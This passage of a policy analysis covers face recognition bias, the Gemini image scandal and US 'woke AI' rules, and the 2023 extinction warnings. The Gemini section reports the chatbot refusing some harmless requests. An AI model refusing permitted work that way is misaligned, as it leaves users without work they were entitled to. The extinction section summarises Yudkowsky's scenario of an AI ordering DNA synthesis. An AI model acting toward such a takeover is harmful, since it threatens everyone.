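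Buolamwini and Gebru tested classifiers that guess a person's sex from one photograph, whereas face recognition software compares two photographs to identify someone. They left identification to future work, although they warned that a mistaken identification could lead to a false accusation. Many people who cited the study ignored the difference. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), they complained that critics had used results from classification studies to condemn face recognition algorithms that those studies had never tested.

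### The mask, the video and the members of Congress

Before the study, Buolamwini found as a graduate student that face-tracking software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask, a memorable image she described in a popular TED talk. In her 2018 video "AI, Ain't I a Woman?" she recited a poem over examples of commercial software mistaking famous black women, including Oprah Winfrey and Michelle Obama, for men. Viewers could see these failures for themselves, as readers of "Machine Bias" could with its paired police photographs. But the software in these examples failed to detect a face or misclassified it, and neither the mask nor the video showed police software matching a face to the wrong person.

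The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supplied that image in July 2018, when it used Rekognition, a service that Amazon was selling to police, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members. The test cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. About 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress, according to Axios' *Why it matters* (2018). That is roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others.

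Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the software on its default setting, which accepted weaker matches than the company recommended for police work. It also told Axios that people should use the results to "review and consider options". These are reasonable objections to the 5 per cent error rate, but nothing required police departments to change the setting. The test also gave legislators a personal interest in the subject. Courthouse News reported that two of the falsely matched members, John Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, wrote to Amazon's chief executive to demand a meeting.

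In *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots*, the ACLU of Northern California used the errors to call for a moratorium on all government use of face surveillance, rather than to ask Amazon for better software. Shalini Kantayya's documentary "Coded Bias", first shown in January 2020, also went from errors to opposition. It began with Buolamwini's mask, then followed Londoners protesting against live police cameras and Brooklyn tenants resisting face recognition at their front door. The film came out too late to influence the first city bans.

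### The reasons in the official texts

In May 2019, Buolamwini testified at a House Oversight Committee hearing on face recognition and civil rights. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, asked her whose faces the software got wrong. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, was more concerned that agencies were monitoring citizens without approval from elected representatives, and he called for a pause. The two concerns could support the same policy, but Congress passed no general limit on police use.

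In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The supervisors voted 8–1, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019). The ordinance, published in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), mentions no error rates. Its findings state that the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live "free of continuous government monitoring". Even a perfectly accurate system could contribute to racial injustice if police used it mainly in black neighbourhoods, and the findings describe how governments have long used surveillance to oppress particular groups.

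An error did play a part in the ordinance's history, but it was made by an automatic number-plate reader, not a face recognition system. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the city's review of surveillance to the false arrest of Denise Green after the reader mistook her car for a stolen one. The ordinance so covers many kinds of surveillance equipment. Departments may use most of them with the board's approval, but may not use face recognition at all.

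Other governments and companies gave different reasons for their limits, as the table shows.

| Measure | Errors or bias among the stated reasons? | Surveillance among the stated reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco's ban, May 2019 | Racial injustice, but not errors | Yes |
| California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras, October 2019 | Yes, false matches of women, young people and people of colour | Yes |
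| IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose face recognition, 8 June 2020 | Racial profiling, with a call for bias testing | Yes |
| Amazon's one-year halt to police use, 10 June 2020 | No, it asked for regulation | No |
| Microsoft's refusal to sell to US police, 11 June 2020 | No, it asked for a law based on human rights | No |
| EU AI Act's limits on live identification, 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The timing of the company moratoria suggests that the protests over George Floyd's death were another cause. The three announcements came within four days of one another, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed Floyd and more than two years after "Gender Shades". The earlier campaign probably still mattered, because the protests do not explain why the companies chose face recognition, which had no part in Floyd's death. The moratoria also had a limited effect, since specialist suppliers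 such as Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web, kept selling to police.

The EU's AI Act forbids police to identify people by their faces in public in real time, with exceptions. Police may do so to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. The act's preamble says that live identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from attending protests, then adds that technical inaccuracies can lead to discrimination.

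The EU's ban has applied since February 2025 and would remain in force even if the software improved. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on live use without exceptions, but national governments insisted on exceptions for policing and security. Both positions are on record, and the governments' reasons had little to do with how people pictured the technology. The act is more lenient about searches of stored photographs and video, which it treats as high-risk, so the main conditions on them do not apply until December 2027.

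### What happened as accuracy improved

The case for banning face recognition because of its errors weakens as companies fix them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the "Gender Shades" test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, Face++'s from 34.5 to 4.1 and IBM's from 34.7 to 17. Amazon's product, which the first study had not included, had an error rate of 31 per cent for the same group. The companies named in the first study had apparently responded to public criticism, but a campaign that relied only on that study's figures would have lost most of its case against Microsoft in little more than a year.

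In 2019 NIST published the first large test of demographic differences in recognition itself. Grother and his colleagues ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms. They counted false negatives, which are failures to match two pictures of the same person, and false positives, which are matches between pictures of different people. A traveller who gets a false negative can usually try again, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

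Grother and colleagues found that false-positive rates often varied between groups by factors of ten to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually varied by less than three. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West and East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the differences were partly due to training data. In American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest false-positive rates. Black people had the lowest false-negative rates, so the software was less likely to miss a black offender, but it was also more likely to misidentify an innocent black person as an offender.

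In the same study, a few of the one-to-many algorithms, including some of the most accurate, had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* used this result to argue that bias could not be inherent in the technology, and pointed out that well-known US government systems already used leading suppliers. This is a good reply to the claim that bias is unavoidable, but it does not help people whose local police use a worse algorithm.

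The software has since improved greatly. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 presentation, Grother (2026) said that a search would succeed every time if it used a recent leading algorithm, the person was in the database, the stored picture was not too old and the new one was reasonably clear and unaltered. But this claim applies only to people who are in the database, and false positives remain uneven across groups. In one of his examples, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match about once in 16 attempts for East Asian women and about once in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

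NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false positives occur even in pristine images, when two people have similar faces, so bad photographs are not the only cause of these differences. It adds that one-to-many searches can magnify the differences between groups if the affected group appears both in the database and among the people searched for. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search of 10 million faces would then produce about ten false matches. If the rate for one group were ten times higher and the database contained only that group, there would be about 100. Some search algorithms work differently and avoid this, so a police force needs to test its own.

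Some American governments relaxed their limits during these years. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's specific approval. The next year it let them use algorithms that found at least 98 per cent of true matches in a NIST test and performed about equally well across races and sexes. Virginia thus turned the argument about errors into a standard that suppliers could meet. The 98 per cent threshold does not limit how often the software picks a wrong person.

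Better accuracy was only one reason governments retreated from their bans. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, when the number of murders was rising. California's moratorium was based on concerns about both errors and surveillance, and legislators let it expire as scheduled at the start of 2023. San Francisco has kept its ban, with what its police department calls "limited exceptions". There are too few cases, and local crime and politics differed too much, to show whether bans based on surveillance last longer than bans based on error.

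### Accurate surveillance in Britain

Critics had said from the start that an accurate system would be worse for the people it was used on. In August 2017, six months before "Gender Shades" appeared, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued in his essay "Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition" that black people would not benefit from helping police software to recognise them. The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a complete ban in 2018, arguing that face recognition made it too cheap and easy to track everyone. Buolamwini wrote in January 2019 that such services could be abused however accurate they were.

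Figures from live cameras in London now make this objection easier to assess. The Metropolitan Police reported that the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave ten false alerts, eight of them about black people. Someone who objects to surveillance itself would object to all of those scans, not just the ten errors, though some people may have been scanned more than once. The police say they immediately delete the data of anyone not matched to their list of wanted people. The cameras also have benefits. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* cites a Home Office figure of more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes including rape and domestic abuse.

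Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias. The system was apparently better, not worse, at recognising black people, and one suspected cause was that the developers had trained the algorithm too heavily on black faces. A separate government test of the same technology found that it correctly matched black men most often and white men least often, although the difference could have been due to chance. If an algorithm recognises black people better than others, wanted black people are more likely to be caught than wanted white people. Campaigners against errors would have trouble calling this a harm, because those matches would all be correct.

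Searches of stored photographs still have the older problem of unequal error rates. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software they use in NPL (2025). In some circumstances the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. Buolamwini and Gebru had found the highest error rates for the same group in a different task eight years earlier.

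The police kept using the system even though they knew it was biased. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to keep it after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

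Britain's wider response was to regulate the technology and keep using it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog, and said face recognition helped police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Britain had better evidence of biased errors in a working police system than San Francisco had in 2019, but chose a milder remedy. Evidence of error does not seem to determine whether a government tries to fix the software or bans it. The choice depends on whether officials value the arrests or distrust the surveillance.

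### Wrongful arrests

Defenders of the focus on error reply that surveillance is an abstract harm until someone goes to jail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had matched a blurry still from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. The police held him for about 30 hours before it became clear he was not the man in the still.

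Williams's case was the first of its kind to become widely known, and it fits Keck and Sikkink's pattern of a harmed person with an identifiable culprit. But the New York Times did not report it until 24 June 2020, more than a year after San Francisco's ban and about two weeks after the company moratoria, so it cannot have caused either. It had a clearer effect on police procedure. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based solely on face recognition results.

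Biased software makes such arrests more likely, but they can happen without it. Police often set a search to return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, all eight will be innocent, even with the best algorithm. Grother and his colleagues noted in 2019 that differences in the algorithm's false-positive rates do not matter in such searches, because the rate is 100 per cent for everyone outside the database. The result depends on the officer who looks at the candidates, and people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. In Detroit, police had asked a security contractor to pick Williams from a set of photographs, although she had seen the theft only on video.

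Wrongful arrests have continued as the software has improved. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June 2026, counted more than a dozen in recent years. In July 2025 US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*).

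In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky addressed that practice. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The principle applies regardless of the suspect's race or the software's accuracy.

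Defenders also say that evidence of bias opened the way to broader limits. Berkeley, California, allows a comparison, because the same council considered the subject before and after the image spread. In 2018 it required city departments to get approval for new surveillance technology, but it did not ban face recognition. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) then proposed a ban, and the council passed one that October. The ACLU ran its test between the two decisions, which fits the claim that errors made the difference. However, San Francisco also passed a ban in that period, and the Berkeley proposal cited it as a precedent. The proposal also cited the council's 2018 ordinance, which recognised surveillance technology as "inherently dangerous to civil liberties". That concern would apply equally to software that never made a mistake.

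## Google's 2024 image errors and the US turn against bias rules

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew black Vikings and black soldiers in Nazi uniform, giving opponents of bias rules a vivid image of their own. President Donald Trump cited errors like these in a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". In the federal purchasing rules that followed, "bias" mostly meant political slant in a chatbot's answers, whereas earlier laws on algorithmic bias dealt with unequal treatment of people. Colorado had passed one of the most ambitious of those laws but repealed it in 2026, before it took effect.

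### What Gemini drew

Google's Gemini began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Older image generators, trained on pictures from the web, often drew doctors and executives as white men, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that users who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want to see people of several ethnicities.

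Raghavan described two faults. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people had no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. This accounts for the Viking images. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, which probably accounts for its apparent refusals to draw white people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentioned these alongside the historical pictures.

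The pictures spread on social media, where some users accused Google of bias against white people, according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. Elon Musk, who owned the social network X and a rival AI company, xAI, was among the loudest critics. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Gemini "went viral" that week and often downplayed or ignored white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

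ProPublica had backed its paired police photographs with a statistical analysis, but nobody seems to have measured how often Gemini made its mistakes. Gemini's critics hardly needed statistics, because Google admitted the fault within days, whereas Northpointe had disputed the charge against COMPAS.

### The examples in the "Woke AI" order

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It says "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) distorts AI and gives three examples. In the first, a major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the second, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. In the third, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

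The order names no company, but the first example is clearly Gemini. The second matches a Fox headline about Gemini from February 2024, and users posted an answer much like the third from Gemini that month. The examples may therefore all come from one product in one month, though they appear to involve three models. That would be weak support for the order's claim that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI".

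All three examples concern what a chatbot shows or writes, and none involves a decision about a person's job, loan or home. The order's definition of DEI lists discrimination by race or sex last, after items that include the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Researchers use those concepts to explain why arrest records can make a risk score unfair. A model that gave this explanation unprompted might count as ideological under the order.

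The order allows federal agencies to buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, only if it follows two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes giving priority to "historical accuracy" and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays to remove the model.

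These demands are milder than the president's language. At the signing Trump denounced "woke Marxist lunacy", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But the order did not apply to private customers, and it let suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. A slanted model could apparently still qualify if its maker disclosed the slant.

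The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The plan told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. It did not mention the framework's separate goal of managing "harmful bias". NIST had already gone further in its agreement with the outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new version of the agreement dropped "AI fairness" and asked the researchers to help reduce "ideological bias".

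### From the order to contracts

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued agencies' instructions for carrying out the order on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) keeps the order's two principles but drops "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. They must ask every LLM supplier for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers.

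For more sensitive uses, agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests. Vought gave the example of "prompt pairs" on political topics, in which a tester changes only the politics of a request and compares the answers. Users published such a pair in early 2023, after ChatGPT wrote an admiring poem about Joe Biden but declined to write one about Trump.

The same method can detect discrimination if the tester changes only the name on a job application. Bloomberg did this in March 2024, two weeks after the Gemini scandal, and found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was less likely to rank CVs first if they had names typical of black Americans. A model that praises both parties equally warmly could still fail a test like Bloomberg's. Vought's memo allows agencies to ask for such tests but does not suggest them.

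The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, weakened the requirements as it wrote them into a standard contract clause. Its draft of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as an example of "ideological dogmas". It required suppliers to disclose known biases, which it described as commercial, political or personal. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency removed the reference to DEI in June but kept the two principles. The June version also took some definitions from version 1.0 of NIST's risk framework, so the original was still in use despite the planned purge.

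Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October. That term had mostly disappeared from it, along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure their models answer factually. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can stop using a model at any time.

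At least one department kept the older meaning of bias. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes". It requires suppliers to test for demographic as well as ideological bias, and officials to consider civil rights before they buy. For now, the rules do not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

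### Colorado's law

Trump signed a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on the day of Vought's memo. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It objected that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, that some state laws made companies build in "ideological bias", and that some reached beyond state borders. It named only Colorado's law, which it warned might force models to "produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

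That quotation leaves out the word "unlawful." Colorado's 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a hiring test with unequal results can be lawful if it is related to the job. An accurate and relevant score therefore would not necessarily have broken Colorado's law, although a nervous company might have changed the score anyway.

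The law covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and insurance. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and to document the systems, assess their impact and manage the risks. These duties went well beyond New York's audits of hiring software.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Businesses objected to the paperwork, and Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, pressed legislators to soften the law. An attempt to do so in the 2025 session failed. In a special session that August, legislators only postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

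xAI sued to block the law in April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups, yet exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes.

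Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May. It dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that it also dropped the diversity provision the Justice Department had challenged. The new law mostly requires disclosure, with some human review of decisions. A rejected tenant may learn that software influenced the landlord's decision, but the landlord no longer has to assess beforehand whether the software discriminates.

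Weiser's office may enforce even these rules lightly at first. They apply from 1 January 2027, and the office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce complained that this promise was not binding and asked for at least another twelve months.

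### What the new meaning leaves out

The table compares how these texts treat the two meanings of bias.

| Text | Political or ideological slant | Unequal treatment of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's law, 2024 | No | Yes, in important decisions about people |
| Vought's memo, December 2025 | Yes | Not expressly |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes, with DEI as the example | Not expressly |
| Energy Department rules, May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
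| GSA clause, October 2026 | Yes, in the government's own tests | Possibly, because "bias" has no definition |

Supporters of the change have a reasonable case on chatbots. Google called the Gemini pictures wrong, and a government that uses LLMs to summarise evidence or answer the public has good reason to want accurate ones. There is also more evidence of political slant than a few screenshots. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 models and found that most gave left-of-centre answers.

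Their case against Colorado depends on a different argument, that a duty to prevent unequal results pushes companies to take race into account. This can happen, as it did when the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no black candidates would have been promoted. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had unlawfully discriminated against the white and Hispanic candidates who did well. But the risk comes from how a company responds to a disparity, and a company can also respond by finding a better test.

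Critics think that talk of truthful AI hides an attack on civil-rights law. Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* argues that the December order was mainly a way to attack "disparate impact" liability, the rule from *Griggs* that a practice can be illegal without intent to discriminate. An unsigned draft order posted by National Review, *Eliminating Discriminatory and Woke State AI Laws* (2025), openly connects the two issues. It claims that Colorado's law "all but requires woke AI", and would have had the attorney general list every state law that defines bias by unequal outcomes without proof of intent. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the draft, so it is weaker evidence than the signed order.

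Federal enforcement retreated in 2025. In April Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending ones on credit and housing. In September the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, planned to close all its disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. Workers can still sue on their own, and deliberate discrimination remains a federal concern, including software programmed to reject older applicants. But most algorithmic bias is unintended, so the retreat affects the cases that an individual would find hardest to detect and prove.

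### The pictures or the election?

Trump was hostile to federal AI policy before the Gemini scandal. Two months earlier, in December 2023, he promised a rally in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had warned in the order that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", as quoted in Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

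For eleven months between the scandal and Trump's return, officials had seen the pictures but Biden was still president. In March 2024 his budget office told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights for discrimination, and Colorado passed its law two months later. Google's images of black Vikings do not seem to have deterred either government, which suggests that the change of administration mattered far more than the images.

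The pictures did not cause the retreat from bias rules on jobs, credit and housing either. Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact came three months before the "Woke AI" order, and it applied to all kinds of discrimination, whether or not software was involved. In Colorado, the recorded objections mostly concerned cost and overregulation, and the governor had voiced doubts from the beginning. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to similar worries elsewhere, including those behind the EU's decision to delay its own AI rules. Federal pressure may explain why the diversity provision disappeared, but legislators had been trying to weaken the law for a year before xAI sued.

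The image had a clearer effect on the wording of the July order. It gave a new administration examples to use, and probably helped steer the order towards chatbots rather than the scoring software that most discrimination law covers. "Historical accuracy" is an odd priority for office software, which suggests the drafters had the pictures of popes and Vikings in mind. Vought's memo and the GSA's drafts repeated the phrase, but the final clause uses only the word "accuracy".

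## The 2023 extinction warnings and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 the idea that AI might kill everyone spread from specialist circles to the agenda of heads of government in about eight months. In March more than a thousand people, many of them researchers and technologists, asked laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models. In May the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Critics said the summit dwelt on remote dangers and neglected people whom AI was already harming. The British government had published a plan for regulating AI on the day the warnings began to attract wide attention, so comparing that plan with what the government did later can help test whether the warnings changed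 its approach.

### From a letter to a sentence

The first warning came from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind *Slaughterbots*. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter is dated 22 March, and by 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The total later reached 31,810, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

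The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. It did not use the word "extinction". Its requests included watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and oversight of large computing facilities. It cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of language models, and they replied within days that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected what companies were doing to people now.

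Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built such a machine under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". It might start, for example, with a machine emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so building artificial life. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. When a Fox News reporter asked President Biden's press secretary about the article the next day, people in the briefing room laughed, which was the kind of reaction that campaigners against killer robots had feared for years.

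Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at, because his research on neural networks underlies current AI systems. On 1 May he said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he feared convincing fakes, lost jobs, "bad actors" and machines more intelligent than people. He no longer thought such machines were at least 30 to 50 years away.

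On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that dealt only with the risk of extinction from AI. It called for making the reduction of this risk "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed. They included Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta.

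The organisers openly sought to change what people could say in public. A preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. An announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that respectable people can hold. Kuran and Sunstein would recognise the method, since a list of eminent believers makes it easier for others to speak.

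### Borrowed catastrophes

The May statement was only part of a frame in Entman's sense. It presented everybody as the victim but included no cause or particular policy. Yudkowsky had supplied both, which gave readers two things to reject. The one-sentence statement left out most of what its signatories disagreed about. Bengio, for instance, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about people using AI to destabilise democracies, launch cyberattacks and spread disinformation, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

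The May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk didn't explain how AI would cause extinction, but its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made up for that. Nobody could remember an AI catastrophe on this scale, but everybody remembered Covid, and most people can picture a mushroom cloud. The availability heuristic normally works through examples of the danger itself, but here it worked through examples of other dangers. Governments already had departments for those dangers, so a minister could treat AI as another one to manage in the same way.

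The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further with the nuclear comparison. It quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the "same level of effort" that countries had put into preventing nuclear war. The comparison is a weak guide to policy because inspectors can count missiles and enrichment plants, and the effects of a warhead are well known, while experts disagreed about what the dangerous object would be in the case of AI and how it would kill people.

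The comparison also grew stronger as people repeated it. In the statement, the signatories only ranked priorities and made no claim about how likely extinction was. The headline of the press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about size. A week later the British government said experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons", though the signatories had not said how AI might endanger humanity.

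### What British ministers said

On 29 March, the day of Yudkowsky's article, UK ministers presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, and proposed no new law at first. It discussed bias and discrimination at some length. It also said a central team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks).

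Officials must have drafted that passage before the pause letter came out. Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT, had already said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. The warnings of 2023 quickly made extinction a higher priority for a government that was already concerned about it.

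On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentioned risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". When the extinction statement appeared, Sunak shared it online and told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

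Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the experts' warning near the top, the clearest sign of that warning's influence. But the planned subject was still broad, covering "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, were one part of it.

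Sunak spoke cautiously about extinction in these weeks. On the day of the announcement he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). When asked at London Tech Week a few days later whether AI posed an existential risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse, and then about risks "that some would call existential", as quoted in The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

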